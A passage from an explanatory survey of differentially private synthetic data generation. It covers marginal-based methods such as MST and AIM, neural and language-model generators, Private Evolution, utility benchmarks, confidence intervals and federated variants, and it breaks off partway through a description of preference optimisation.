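MST, from the same paper, takes its name from the maximum spanning tree, a way of connecting all the columns using the strongest links and no loops. It works as follows:

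1. It measures each column on its own.
2. It estimates every pair of columns as if they were unrelated, and scores each pair by the total difference between this estimate and the true counts. A high score means that the columns are strongly related.
3. It picks high-scoring pairs until they connect all the columns in a tree.
4. It measures the chosen pairs, fits the graphical model and generates rows.

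The scores come from the real records, so always picking the highest one would leak information. MST instead uses the exponential mechanism, which picks option $r$ with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon q_r/2\Delta}$, where $q_r$ is its score and $\Delta$ is the most that one record can change a score (here, 1). At $\varepsilon = 0.25$ per choice, a pair whose score is 20 higher than another's is about 12 times as likely to be picked, so clearly related columns are nearly always chosen over unrelated ones, while the choice between pairs with similar scores is close to random. Each choice adds $\varepsilon^2/8$ to the zCDP privacy loss. MST uses a third of its privacy budget for choosing pairs and the rest for measuring.

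A tree over 98 columns has 97 links, out of 4,753 possible pairs. Fitting is fast because a tree has no loops. But MST measures only 97 pairs even if the dataset is huge and the privacy budget is large, and it selects all of them before measuring any.

### Choosing as it goes: AIM

McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *AIM*, let the choice depend on what the model has already learned. The user first supplies a workload, a list of the marginals that the synthetic data should reproduce well. AIM measures the single columns and fits a model to them. It then repeatedly picks the marginal where measuring would help most, measures it with noise and refits the model. The score for a candidate $r$ is

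$$q_r = w_r\left(\lVert M_r(D) - M_r(\hat p)\rVert_1 - \sqrt{2/\pi}\;\sigma\, n_r\right).$$

The first term in the brackets is the current model's total error on that marginal. The second is the error that would remain after a noisy measurement of the marginal, which grows with the number of cells $n_r$. The weight $w_r$ is larger for marginals that overlap more with the workload.

With $\sigma = 4.5$, the second term is about 360 for a marginal of 100 cells and 3,600 for one of 1,000 cells. In a dataset of 1,000 people, two sets of counts can differ by at most 2,000 in total, so the larger marginal is never worth measuring, however wrong the model is about it. With 100,000 people, an error of 3,600 would be modest, and AIM may well choose the larger marginal. The candidates include smaller marginals contained in those on the user's list, so AIM can measure two of three columns when the dataset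 has too few people for all three.

AIM doesn't require the number of rounds to be set in advance. With 15 columns and $\rho = 0.5$, it starts with $\sigma \approx 16$, a noise level high enough for the budget to last 240 rounds. Whenever a measurement changes the model by less than the noise would explain, AIM halves $\sigma$ for the next round and makes the choice of marginal more precise, which together quadruple the budget used per round. It stops when it has used the whole budget, about 10% of it on choosing marginals and 90% on measuring them. It also excludes any marginal that would make the graphical model exceed a fixed memory limit.

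Capano and colleagues attribute AIM's advantage over MST at the same $\varepsilon$ to measuring the most informative statistics first. MWEM-PGM, an intermediate method, also picks the worst-fitting pair in each round, but its user has to guess how many rounds will work well. AIM remains the standard choice. *PRISMA* (2026), a system that generates synthetic car sensor data, uses AIM because it did best in an earlier benchmark.

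Another advantage of AIM is that its errors can be estimated without looking at the data again. For a marginal of 100 cells measured once with $\sigma = 4.5$, the formula from McKenna, Mullins and colleagues gives 95% confidence that the noisy counts are off by no more than 636 in total. The bound on the synthetic table's error is this figure plus the distance between the noisy counts and the synthetic table, which anyone with both can calculate. This bound is useful for 100,000 records, but for 1,000 records it mainly shows that the synthetic counts could be far off.

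### What small marginals miss

Some patterns don't show up in any small marginal. Suppose a table has ten random yes-or-no columns and a label that is 1 if the number of yeses is even. Knowing nine of the ten columns doesn't help predict the label, so every marginal that leaves out a column looks like chance. Tran, Backurs and colleagues (2026) tested the leading methods on tables of this kind in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4*, and the methods soon failed as the number of columns grew. This pattern is extreme, and the paper found that the usual test datasets depend almost entirely on simple relationships. That makes marginal methods look good, perhaps better than they would on other tables.

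A different problem arises when nearly every column in a table is related to every other, because the graphical model then has to handle large groups of columns together. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Chen, Gong and Wang, 2026) calculates that with 100 values per column, a group of three columns has $10^6$ combinations and a group of five has $10^{10}$, which is too many to fit. AIM's memory limit prevents the program from failing, but only by leaving out relationships that matter. The paper's own method, MargNet, chooses and measures marginals as AIM does but trains a neural network to produce rows that match them. Training uses only the noisy counts, so it needs no further noise.

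### Training a neural generator with noisy gradients

Other neural generators learn from the real records themselves and get their guarantee from DP-SGD.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to turn random numbers into rows or images, and a discriminator to distinguish these from real ones. Only the discriminator is trained directly on real records, so only its gradients need clipping and noise. The generator learns from the discriminator's feedback, which counts as post-processing, so the privacy guarantee covers it too. Training the two networks against each other is unstable even without privacy, and the noise makes it worse.

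A diffusion model has a simpler task. Training adds random noise to a record and teaches one network to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and work back to a plausible record. Privacy comes from the separate noise that DP-SGD adds to the gradients, not from the noise added to the records. As with other networks, engineers can train a diffusion model on public images, then fine-tune it privately on the sensitive ones.

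Language models can also generate tables if each row is written as a sentence, such as "age is 32, sex is female, income is >50k". Pretraining gives the model some information about how age, education and income are related, which a table of counts lacks. But in *DP-2Stage*, Afonja, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that direct fine-tuning with DP-SGD wastes much of the privacy budget. Much of each sentence consists of column names, commas and the word "is", which are the same in every row and contain no personal information. The model still has to learn them from noisy gradients, and it often fails to produce coherent rows.

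One solution is to teach the generator the table format first, without noise, on a made-up or unrelated public table, and then fine-tune it privately on the real one. This raised the F1 score of classifiers trained on the synthetic rows by 12–25% compared with private fine-tuning alone. In one version, the made-up table used the real columns' value ranges, so the guarantee holds only if those ranges are public. Shuffling the column order, which helps when there is no privacy noise, made private training harder.

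Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues point out that ordinary language-model training also handles numerical errors poorly. If the correct value is 10.0, it treats the answers 19.0 and 10.1 much alike, because each has one wrong digit. DP-LLMTGen, one of the methods they review, adds a penalty for the size of the error.

Every training step in all of these methods uses up some of the privacy budget, so designers may have to stop training before the model is good, whereas MST measures each column and each chosen pair of columns only once. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues consider private fine-tuning of a language model the best way to produce synthetic text when there is enough data and computing power. They suggest having at least tens of thousands of privacy units, which rules out most single hospital departments.

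### PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN adds noise to the votes of several discriminators instead of the gradients of one. It divides the real records into separate groups and trains a "teacher" discriminator on each group. The teachers then vote on whether a generated row looks real or fake. A "student" discriminator learns only from the noisy votes, and the generator trains only against the student, so neither uses the real records directly.

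If 90 of 100 teachers label a row fake, a little noise will hardly ever change the result. Each record belongs to only one group, so it can change only one teacher's vote. The teachers can train without noise because nobody outside sees them. But every vote uses up some privacy, and having more teachers leaves fewer records for each. Chen, Gong and Wang add that a yes or no carries much less information than a set of counts.

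### Private Evolution

Private Evolution, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2023, doesn't train anything on the private records. Lin, Baltrusaitis and colleagues (2025), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3*, describe the procedure:

1. A public model generates a set of random samples, such as pictures of birds.
2. Each private record votes for the sample most similar to it. For images and text, the program usually measures similarity by converting both into lists of numbers (embeddings) and comparing the distance between them.
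3. The program adds Gaussian noise to the vote totals.
4. It draws winners at random, favouring samples with more votes.
5. The public model makes variations of the winners, and the next round of voting begins.

The samples that survive the last round form the synthetic dataset. The method only needs the model to generate random samples and variations of a given sample, so it can use commercial models whose owners don't let outsiders fine-tune them. The model's owner never sees a private record. Lin and colleagues report that, for text, the method is up to 66 times faster than private training, and that Microsoft and Apple have adopted it.

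The privacy calculation is the same as for marginals. Each record has one vote per round, so the totals have a sensitivity of 1, and a budget of $\rho = 0.5$ over 20 rounds again gives noise with a standard deviation of 4.5. If 1,000 records vote on 1,000 candidates, the average candidate gets one vote and the noise determines the winners. With 100,000 records, the average is 100 votes and the noise hardly matters. The number of candidates therefore has to stay small relative to the number of records. Lin and colleagues ran into this limit when they considered selecting faces from a public collection of 1.2 million computer-generated images. They start with a small random selection and look for variations among the winners' nearest neighbours, rather than holding a single vote on the whole collection.

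A second limit is the public model. When the private records were handwritten digits and the model had learned from everyday photographs, a classifier trained on the synthetic digits was right only 27.9% of the time at $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with 10% for guessing. Votes can pick the pictures that look most like digits, but that doesn't help much if none of them looks like a digit. Replacing the model with a conventional simulator, a program that generates images from adjustable settings, raised the accuracy to 89.1%.

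### When does Private Evolution work?

Theory only partly explains why the method works in practice. A convergence analysis by González, Fanti and Ramdas (2025), like the original one, modelled variations as random steps, equally likely in every direction. The resulting bounds require a number of records that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026) point out that with embeddings of 128 numbers, halving the error would take about $2^{128}$ times as many records. The method works with ordinary datasets, so these bounds must overstate how many records it needs.

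They argue that the missing part is the public model. A language model's variations of a sentence are also sentences, and these occupy a small part of the space of possible embeddings. If that part has $k$ dimensions, their bound on the error shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{1/k}$$

for $n$ private records, whatever the length of the embedding. They measured an effective dimension of about 15 for typical text generators, and earlier work had found about 150 for images. This is a huge improvement on 128 dimensions for text, but it doesn't fully explain the method's success. At $k = 15$, halving the bound still takes about 33,000 times as many records.

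The bound also assumes that variations have a fair chance of moving closer to the private records. Suppose the model can move only along a winding path that first leads away from the records. Every variation is then farther from them than the current sample, so the process keeps selecting the current sample and gets stuck.

McMillan and colleagues also found that the usual ways of picking winners can miss entire groups of records. Suppose the program keeps the ten candidates with the most votes. If ten near-identical candidates close to a large group have 90 votes each, a candidate that alone represents a group of 50 people loses. Random drawing can also miss groups. Their alternative, GAPE, uses the distances between candidates to spread out the winners. They prove that it finds every group, provided the groups are far apart and large enough. The minimum size grows with $\sqrt{n}$. For a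 million records at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, their formula gives a minimum of 3,700 people, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, so patients with a rare disease would still have no assurance that the synthetic data include anyone like them. On real text, GAPE performed about as well as earlier versions and in several settings covered more of the variety in the data.

### Private Evolution for tables

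Early attempts to use Private Evolution with language models on tables did no better than simple baselines. Tran and colleagues' version, Tab-PE, uses no language model and starts with rows of random values. To vary a row, it occasionally replaces a category with a random one and adds a small random amount to each number. These changes become smaller and rarer as the rounds go on. Each private record counts as a vote for the row that matches it best across all columns.

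Because the votes compare entire rows, they can pick up patterns that no small marginal shows, such as the even-or-odd label. On tables with complicated relationships, classifiers trained on Tab-PE's data were up to 10% more accurate than those trained on AIM's, and Tab-PE ran up to 28 times faster. Tab-PE assumes that the smallest and largest possible values of each numerical column are known, and it uses the exact number of private records in each class to decide how many rows to generate. If these figures aren't public, they also need noise and a share of the privacy budget.

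### Why extra rows cost no privacy

All of these methods use the real records only to produce noisy counts, gradients or votes. Drawing synthetic rows is post-processing, so $\varepsilon$ stays the same for a thousand rows or a billion. A hospital can also delete the generator and release only the rows. This doesn't change the formal guarantee, but it gives attackers less information because they can't probe the model with prompts they choose.

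*CoRTeC* (Nnona, 2026) separates the two stages completely. The institution uses its entire privacy budget on a file of noisy counts, which staff can inspect before releasing it. In one example based on census data, the file gives the number of graduates who work forty hours a week as 762, with Laplace noise of scale 25. Anyone can then turn the file into rows with a statistical program or a language model, and can do so again when a better model comes out. Because the institution has to choose its counts beforehand, the result is less accurate on pairs of columns than AIM's.

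However, drawing more rows adds no information about the real people. In the fitted census model, women at school make up 22% of the population instead of the true 10%. A million rows from that model would reproduce the 22% very precisely. An analyst who treated those rows as a million real people would calculate a tiny margin of error around the wrong answer.

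## How useful is private synthetic data compared with the real records?

The usefulness of private synthetic data depends on what people do with it. A hospital may want to count patients, train a model that predicts readmissions or estimate the effect of a treatment, and a synthetic dataset can be good enough for one task and useless for another. Researchers therefore measure utility in several ways, and a good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on the others.

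### What the measures test

The simplest measures compare marginals. Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences between the real and synthetic shares in every cell of a table, then halves the sum. If 60% of the real patients are women but 70% of the synthetic ones are, the distance is 0.1, so a tenth of the synthetic rows would have to change for the tables to match. Researchers usually average this distance over all pairs of columns, and many also compare counts over three columns.

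Another common test is to train a model on the synthetic rows and check its predictions on real records left out of the generator's training data. Researchers usually report the result as F1 or AUC, which are not comparable with each other.

In the most demanding tests, researchers repeat a published analysis on the synthetic data and check whether they reach the same conclusions, for example whether a regression coefficient keeps its sign and statistical significance. In simulations, where they know the true value, they can also count how often a 95% confidence interval contains it.

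Nnona uses the Adult dataset to show how much these measures can disagree. The dataset contains American census records labelled by whether each person earned more than $50,000. Each row of the table describes 300 rows of data.

| Data | Distance over pairs of columns | AUC of a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.107 | 0.870 |
| Real records with the income labels shuffled | 0.110 | 0.485 |
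| Rows that a language model wrote from the column names alone | 0.307 | 0.850 |

Shuffling the labels destroys every link between income and the other columns, but few pairs include income, so the average distance hardly changes. The language model's rows, by contrast, match the real population poorly but train a good classifier, although the model received no private statistics. Adult has been public for decades, and about 70% of the model's rows were exact copies of the file's first 25 records. A high score on Adult is therefore weak evidence that a generator based on a language model has learned anything from private data.

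### Marginal methods against neural generators

Cormode and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark of 12 methods on seven datasets, in which marginal methods such as MST beat all the GANs. *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) added a diffusion model, TabDDPM, trained with DP-SGD. The table shows F1 scores on real test records at $\varepsilon = 1$, averaged over four kinds of classifier. GEM is a neural generator trained on noisy counts, and PrivSyn is a marginal method that adjusts a table's rows to fit each marginal in turn.

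| Dataset | Real data | AIM | GEM | TabDDPM | PrivSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (US survey) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Employment (US survey) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Bank marketing | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Particle physics | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Loans | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

AIM's F1 score comes within 0.02 of the real data's on three datasets. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.2 to 5 improved the score by at most 0.04, and at $\varepsilon = 5$ it was still 0.05 below the real data's on the bank and physics datasets. Noise is therefore probably not the main cause of the remaining gap. Grouping numbers into ranges and leaving some relationships unmeasured could both contribute.

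The neural generators also hardly improved with a larger privacy budget, and their scores were much lower to begin with. On the income data, GEM's score fell from 0.70 to 0.66 as $\varepsilon$ rose from 0.2 to 5, and TabDDPM's stayed near 0.4. Cormode and colleagues mention an earlier study that found the same weakness in neural methods and called it "utility recovery incapability".

PrivSyn's results show that accurate marginals don't guarantee better classifiers. Its average error on three-column counts in the income data was 0.002, almost as low as AIM's 0.001 and far below TabDDPM's 0.064. Yet classifiers trained on its rows did no better than those trained on TabDDPM's. Fitting marginals one at a time can lose relationships that hold across the whole table.

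MargNet, which trains a neural network to match noisy marginals, comes close to AIM on some tables and does better on others. Chen and colleagues found AIM slightly better on Adult at $\varepsilon = 10$, with a distance over pairs of columns of 0.016, compared with 0.022 for MargNet. MargNet did better on artificial data with 50 strongly correlated columns, with a distance of 0.121 compared with AIM's 0.163. With 30 such columns, AIM left about 80% of the pairs unmeasured, while MargNet measured them all. MargNet also did better on readings from body-worn motion sensors at $\varepsilon$ of 5 and above. Chen and colleagues compared only marginals on these correlated datasets, so it is unclear whether MargNet's rows would also train better models. A GAN trained with DP-SGD still did worse than MargNet on Adult and similar tables at $\varepsilon = 10$.

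In Nnona's tests, privately fine-tuned language models produced less useful synthetic data than AIM. Classifiers trained on 1,000 rows of AIM's synthetic data for the Adult dataset at $\varepsilon = 2$ reached an AUC of 0.888, compared with 0.892 for 1,000 real records. Data from a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters gave 0.845, which is lower than the 0.860 that another language model achieved from the column names alone. Nnona thinks the test understates how well the fine-tuning method works.

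### The SynQP scores

*SYNQP* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three generators, with and without noise, on a simulated population with diabetes data. CTGAN is a GAN for tables, and TVAE is another kind of neural network. A Gaussian copula is a simpler statistical model that describes each column's distribution and the correlations between columns. The AUC comes from a logistic regression trained on the synthetic data. The Hellinger distance compares single columns and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap.

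| Generator | AUC without noise | AUC with noise | Distance without noise | Distance with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| TVAE | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The regression trained on the noisy CTGAN data had an AUC of 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Yet the data's columns looked almost as realistic as the copula's and much more realistic than TVAE's.

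These scores do not show how much accuracy is lost under differential privacy at any standard $\varepsilon$, so the copula's loss of only 0.05 of AUC in the table should not be read as the loss at a standard $\varepsilon$ of 0.8. Hu and colleagues replaced each training value $x$ with $(1-\varepsilon)x$ plus $\varepsilon$ times a random number, and set $\varepsilon = 0.8$, which made each value one fifth real and four fifths noise. A larger $\varepsilon$ here means more noise, the reverse of its usual meaning, and they prove no formal guarantee.

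### Rare classes

Rare groups have the same problem as small datasets. If 100 of a hospital's 100,000 patients have a certain disease, a table of that disease by ten age bands has an average of ten of those patients per band. The noise is as large relative to these counts as it was for the hospital with only 1,000 patients.

Classifiers trained on synthetic data can miss even a fairly common class entirely. *DPDSyn* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested generators on 55,692 health records, about 37% of them from smokers. Three kinds of classifier trained on MST's data identified no smokers, so their F1 for smokers was zero. Their accuracy was still 63%, because most people in the data do not smoke. AIM's data gave an F1 of about 0.55 and the real data 0.69. The paper does not state the $\varepsilon$ for these tests.

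A likely reason is that MST measures so few pairs of columns. With 25 columns, its tree contains 24 of the 300 possible pairs, so smoking may be linked to only one or two other columns. If smokers are a minority in every group those columns define, the best guess for everyone is "non-smoker".

F1 can also be high despite such a failure. On a liver disease dataset, a classifier trained on MST's data had an accuracy of 70.5% and an F1 of 0.827. A model that always predicts the class F1 was measuring gets exactly these scores, because about 70.5% of the test records belonged to that class. Even so, the scores look much better than any of the smoking results.

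### Gaps between groups

Average scores can also hide differences between men and women or between ethnic groups. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, found that private synthetic data can widen the gaps between groups. They trained classifiers on synthetic data from AIM and MST, with $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 20, using one artificial dataset and three real ones covering income and reoffending. They also tested whether standard fairness corrections still work on private synthetic data.

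With AIM's data, the corrections reduced the gap between groups in the share of true positives the model identified (for example, the share of high earners it recognised among women and among men) by 0.12 on average, and the gap in how often it gave a positive prediction by 0.09. Each gap shrank in about three quarters of the comparisons. But the gap in accuracy grew by 0.02 on average and shrank in only 40% of comparisons, so a correction can make a model fairer by one standard and less fair by another.

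Corrections that adjust a finished model's predictions worked best. One of them, reject option classification, changes predictions only for people near the decision threshold. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that such methods do well because they do not have to learn the correction from distorted training data. Reweighting the synthetic records before training also helped, but usually reduced accuracy more. Corrected models trained on MST's data remained much less accurate than corrected models trained on real data, even at large $\varepsilon$.

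Adjusting the predictions requires some records with known outcomes, and the main tests used real records that the privacy guarantee did not cover. The conclusions stayed the same when Angelozzi and Arcolezi used private synthetic records instead, so an organisation could adjust the predictions without exposing anyone else's data.

### Confidence intervals

Synthetic data can produce misleading confidence intervals even without privacy noise. Suppose a hospital fits a normal distribution to its patients' blood pressure and draws synthetic patients from it. The synthetic average will differ from the population average partly because the real patients were a sample, and partly because the synthetic patients are a sample too. An analyst who treats the synthetic patients as real allows for only one round of sampling. The table shows the result without privacy noise.

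| Synthetic rows per real record | How often a "95%" interval contains the truth | Width compared with an interval from real data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 3.2 times |
| 1 | 83% | The same |
| 10 | 45% | 0.32 times |

*Differentially Private Synthetic Data with Private Density Estimation* (2024) shows that ordinary intervals can remain valid for large private datasets if there are far fewer synthetic rows than real ones, but the intervals are then much wider. Private-PGM's rounding avoids most of the extra sampling error, but intervals calculated from its rows still don't account for the privacy noise.

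That noise makes the intervals even less reliable. Asiaee and Pal (2026) warn in *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families* that analysing private synthetic data as if they were real can make confidence intervals badly miscalibrated. They expect these intervals to miss the true value far too often, especially when $\varepsilon$ is small.

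They propose releasing the noisy statistics themselves, because anyone who knows how much noise the hospital added can include it in the calculation. For an average, the correct variance is

$$\frac{s^2}{n} + \sigma^2,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the patients' values and $\sigma$ that of the privacy noise. Suppose $s = 1$ and the hospital limits every value to between −5 and 5. With 1,000 patients, replacing one of them changes the average by at most 0.01, so $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$ require $\sigma \approx 0.042$. The correct 95% interval is then the noisy average plus or minus 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the real data. An analyst who drew 1,000 synthetic patients around the noisy average and treated them as real would also use 0.06, and that interval would contain the truth only about 69% of the time. With 100,000 patients, the privacy noise makes the interval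 less than 1% wider.

Analysts who need full synthetic rows can use several synthetic datasets instead of one. *Noise-Aware Statistical Inference with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) describes a method that accounts for the known privacy noise, generates many datasets from different plausible models and uses the spread of their results to widen the confidence intervals. In a test with 2,000 records and three yes-or-no columns, Private-PGM's estimates were right on average, but its intervals were too narrow. Using many datasets fixed this when $\varepsilon$ was 1 or more, but at smaller values modeling the noise was also necessary.

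Using many synthetic datasets does not give reliable intervals with every generator. In a simulation in *Inference With Combining Rules From Multiple Differentially Private Synthetic Datasets* (2024), the intervals were reliable at every $\varepsilon$ tested for one generator, only at $\varepsilon = 5$ and above for DP-CTGAN, and only at $\varepsilon = 5{,}000{,}000$ for a third, a value that gives no meaningful privacy.

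### Sleep and stress among students

In *Aim High, Stay Private*, Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025) used AIM to publicly release private synthetic health data on about 600 first-year students at the University of Vermont. The students wore rings that tracked their sleep and heart rate, and answered weekly surveys. The researchers could not share the original records because combinations of answers could identify people.

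The synthetic data was tested on two analyses that researchers had already done with the original records. The first predicted students' stress scores from 12 survey answers, and its $R^2$ is the share of the variation in stress that the model explained. The second, a published regression on a smaller dataset of ring measurements, estimated how stress changed with sleep and over the semester.

| $\varepsilon$ | $R^2$ | Change in stress per extra hour of sleep | Change in stress per week |
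|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | +0.13 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.68 | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| 10 | 0.69 | −0.21 | −0.33 |
| 20 | 0.64 | −0.94 | −0.27 |
| 100 | 0.73 | −0.68 | −0.46 |
| Real data | 0.71 | −0.90 | −0.33 |

Ghasemizade and colleagues recommend $\varepsilon = 5$ as a reasonable compromise. That seems fair for prediction, since the model explained nearly as much of the variation as it did with the real data. The regression gave the right direction for both effects but underestimated the effect of sleep by about two thirds. At $\varepsilon = 1$, students who slept more wrongly appeared to be more stressed.

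The results do not improve steadily as $\varepsilon$ grows, so chance must account for some of the differences. The distance over pairs of columns would not have revealed the problem with sleep, because it was almost the same at $\varepsilon = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 50$ while the estimated effect nearly doubled. A researcher could use this release to look for patterns worth studying, but should check the size of any effect against the real records.

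### When to release something else

An organisation that already knows which questions it wants to answer can usually answer them more accurately without synthetic data. Suppose the hospital with a budget of $\rho = 0.5$ wants to know how many women have diabetes. If it uses the whole budget on that count, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 4.5 per cell when it measures 20 marginals for a synthetic dataset. And if none of the marginals includes both sex and diabetes, the synthetic count depends on how the generator models the relationship between them.

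Nnona's release of chosen counts shows the same advantage. It included the share of high earners in groups defined by education, working hours and marital status. In 1,000 synthetic rows built from those counts, the average error in such shares was 0.008, compared with 0.028 for AIM and 0.031 for a sample of 1,000 real records. In exchange, the release was less accurate over pairs of columns, with a distance of 0.089 compared with 0.072 for AIM.

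An organisation that needs only one prediction model can train that model privately and release it. The whole privacy budget then goes to training the model, and there is no generator that could lose a relationship the model needs. Jia and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this approach. They trained a classifier with DP-SGD and used it to label synthetic records. New models trained on those records reached an F1 of 0.65 on the smoking data, compared with 0.61 for the best of the other generators, but there was little or no advantage on the other three datasets. The comparison is not entirely fair, because their synthetic records contain the real columns in shuffled order without any noise, so the dataset as a whole is not differentially private.

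Synthetic data is most useful when the questions are still unknown, or when people need rows to work with, for example to write and test the code for an analysis. The hospital can reserve part of its privacy budget for these users. Once they have settled on an analysis, the hospital can run it on the real records and release the result with a known amount of noise.

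## What happens when federated learning and synthetic data are combined?

In federated learning, the developers of a phone keyboard can't see users' text, because it stays on the phones. If the model suddenly gets worse, they can't read a few examples of its mistakes to find out why. A private generator trained across the phones could give them artificial examples to read instead. Unlike a hospital that releases synthetic data, they couldn't check these examples against the real data.

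Model size is another reason to combine the two methods. Ponomareva and colleagues report that current production systems can reliably train models of up to about 100 million parameters on phones, while good text generators have billions. If the phones only help a server choose or improve synthetic text, the server can use that text to train models of any size. Training each new model on the text is post-processing, so it causes no further privacy loss.

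### Finding bugs with a federated GAN

Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, imagined a banking app that reads handwritten cheques. A faulty update swaps black and white in the images on half the phones. The developers notice that users are correcting more characters but can't see the images.

DP-FedAvg-GAN splits the training of a GAN between the phones and the server. Each phone trains the discriminator on its own images and on fakes from the current generator, then returns a clipped update. The server averages the updates, adds noise, and trains the generator against the new discriminator. Training the generator doesn't require real images, so the phones don't have to do it.

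Augenstein and colleagues trained one GAN on data from users whose handwriting the app recognised well and another on data from users whose handwriting it recognised badly. The generated characters were crude, but comparing the two sets made it obvious that colours had been swapped.

This simulation had almost no formal privacy. With ten users per round and a noise multiplier of 0.01, $\varepsilon$ was about 10 million. For an app with 2 million users, the researchers projected an $\varepsilon$ between 1.48 and 2.38, using 1,000 users per round and a noise multiplier of 1. The average update would contain the same amount of noise as in the simulation, because the ratio of the noise multiplier to the number of users per round is the same ($0.01/10 = 1/1{,}000$), but they did not run training at that scale.

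### Tables split across clients: FLAIM

*FLAIM* (Maddock, Cormode and Maple, 2023) adapts AIM, a method for tables, to federated learning. AIM repeatedly measures whichever marginal the current model gets most wrong. In the federated version, each client in the cohort uses its own records to choose the marginal, then sends the counts through secure aggregation. The server adds noise to the totals and refits the model.

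Unusual clients cause trouble here. Suppose one of the clients is a maternity hospital. Even if the shared model describes the combined patients of all hospitals perfectly, its table of sex by age looks badly wrong to this hospital, which therefore keeps choosing that table. FLAIM corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of how unusual the client is. For client $k$ and a set of columns $q$, the estimate is

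$$\tilde\tau_k(q) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{j \in q} \lVert M_j(D_k) - \tilde M_j(D)\rVert_1 ,$$

where $M_j(D_k)$ contains the client's counts for column $j$ and $\tilde M_j(D)$ is a noisy estimate of the overall counts. The maternity hospital differs greatly on sex and age, so that pair's score falls.

The correction requires measuring every column again in every round. With 15 columns, ten rounds and one choice per round, the paper's formula gives 2.5 times as much noise per measurement as the uncorrected version. The correction was still worthwhile in tests with 100 clients, a tenth of them taking part in each round, at $\varepsilon = 1$. The table shows the average error over 64 three-column marginals, where 0 is a perfect match.

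| Dataset | FLAIM without correction | FLAIM with correction | AIM with all records in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Census | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Credit | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Much of the remaining gap comes from missing clients. If each client has a 10% chance of joining a round, about a third take part in none of the first ten rounds. Maddock and colleagues also tested DistAIM, which keeps encrypted shares of the clients' counts from earlier rounds and chooses marginals from the combined data. When each method used its best number of rounds, DistAIM had half of FLAIM's error on Adult but needed 1,300 times as much communication per client.

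FLAIM's guarantee applies to one record at a time. That suits hospitals where each patient has one row, but on a phone it would protect each entry separately rather than everything the user has typed.

### PrE-Text: votes instead of gradients

*PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) applied Private Evolution to text held by clients. The server sends each client embeddings of up to 2,048 synthetic texts, and the client votes for one of them for each text it holds. Secure aggregation reveals only the noisy totals. The server subtracts a fixed threshold from every total, which removes many candidates whose votes are mostly noise. It then creates variations of the winning texts by masking some of their words and having a public model fill the gaps.

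LLaMA-2-7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters, then writes 2 million similar texts, using the winners from all 11 rounds as examples. This step uses no additional private data. The server uses the resulting texts to train DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million parameters that is small enough for a phone.

Votes need far less noise than gradients because there are fewer numbers to protect. For the same noise multiplier and clipping bound, a noise vector with 82 million coordinates has about 200 times the norm of one with 2,048. Clients also upload 2,048 numbers per round instead of 82 million, and use a sixth as much computing time on each text.

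Hou and colleagues tested the method on four collections of text, each divided among 1,250 clients. At $\varepsilon = 1.29$, PrE-Text's models predicted between 65.0% and 71.8% of next tokens correctly, 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more than DP-FTRL. They were also 1.1 to 1.7 points more accurate than a model trained on 2 million texts that LLaMA wrote from public examples alone, so the clients' votes did help. DP-FedAvg barely matched that public-only model, as expected with so few clients.

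The server can also improve models too large to fit on a phone. Fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B on 50,000 of the synthetic texts at $\varepsilon = 1.29$ raised its accuracy from 45.8% to 52.2% on job advertisements, but only from 46.0% to 47.5% on questions about programming. Three of the collections treated as private came from a public web dataset released before LLaMA-2, so the model may already have seen some of their text.

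### POPri: votes as preferences

Private Evolution discards the losing texts and never changes the generator itself. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, use the losers as well. Their method, POPri, treats the clients' feedback as a ranking and tunes the generator to produce more of what ranks highly:

1. The server writes 1,800 prompts, and LLaMA-3-8B, a public model, answers each one ten times.
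2. Each client calculates how similar each of the 18,000 answers is to its own texts on average, using the cosine of the angle between embeddings. It clips this list of scores to a length of 1 and adds its share of the noise.
3. Secure aggregation gives the server the noisy total score of each answer.
4. For each prompt, the server takes the answer ranked first as "preferred" and the one ranked fifth as "rejected", and tunes the generator on these pairs.

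The tuning method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers also use to adapt chatbots to people's preferences. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_r$, it minimises

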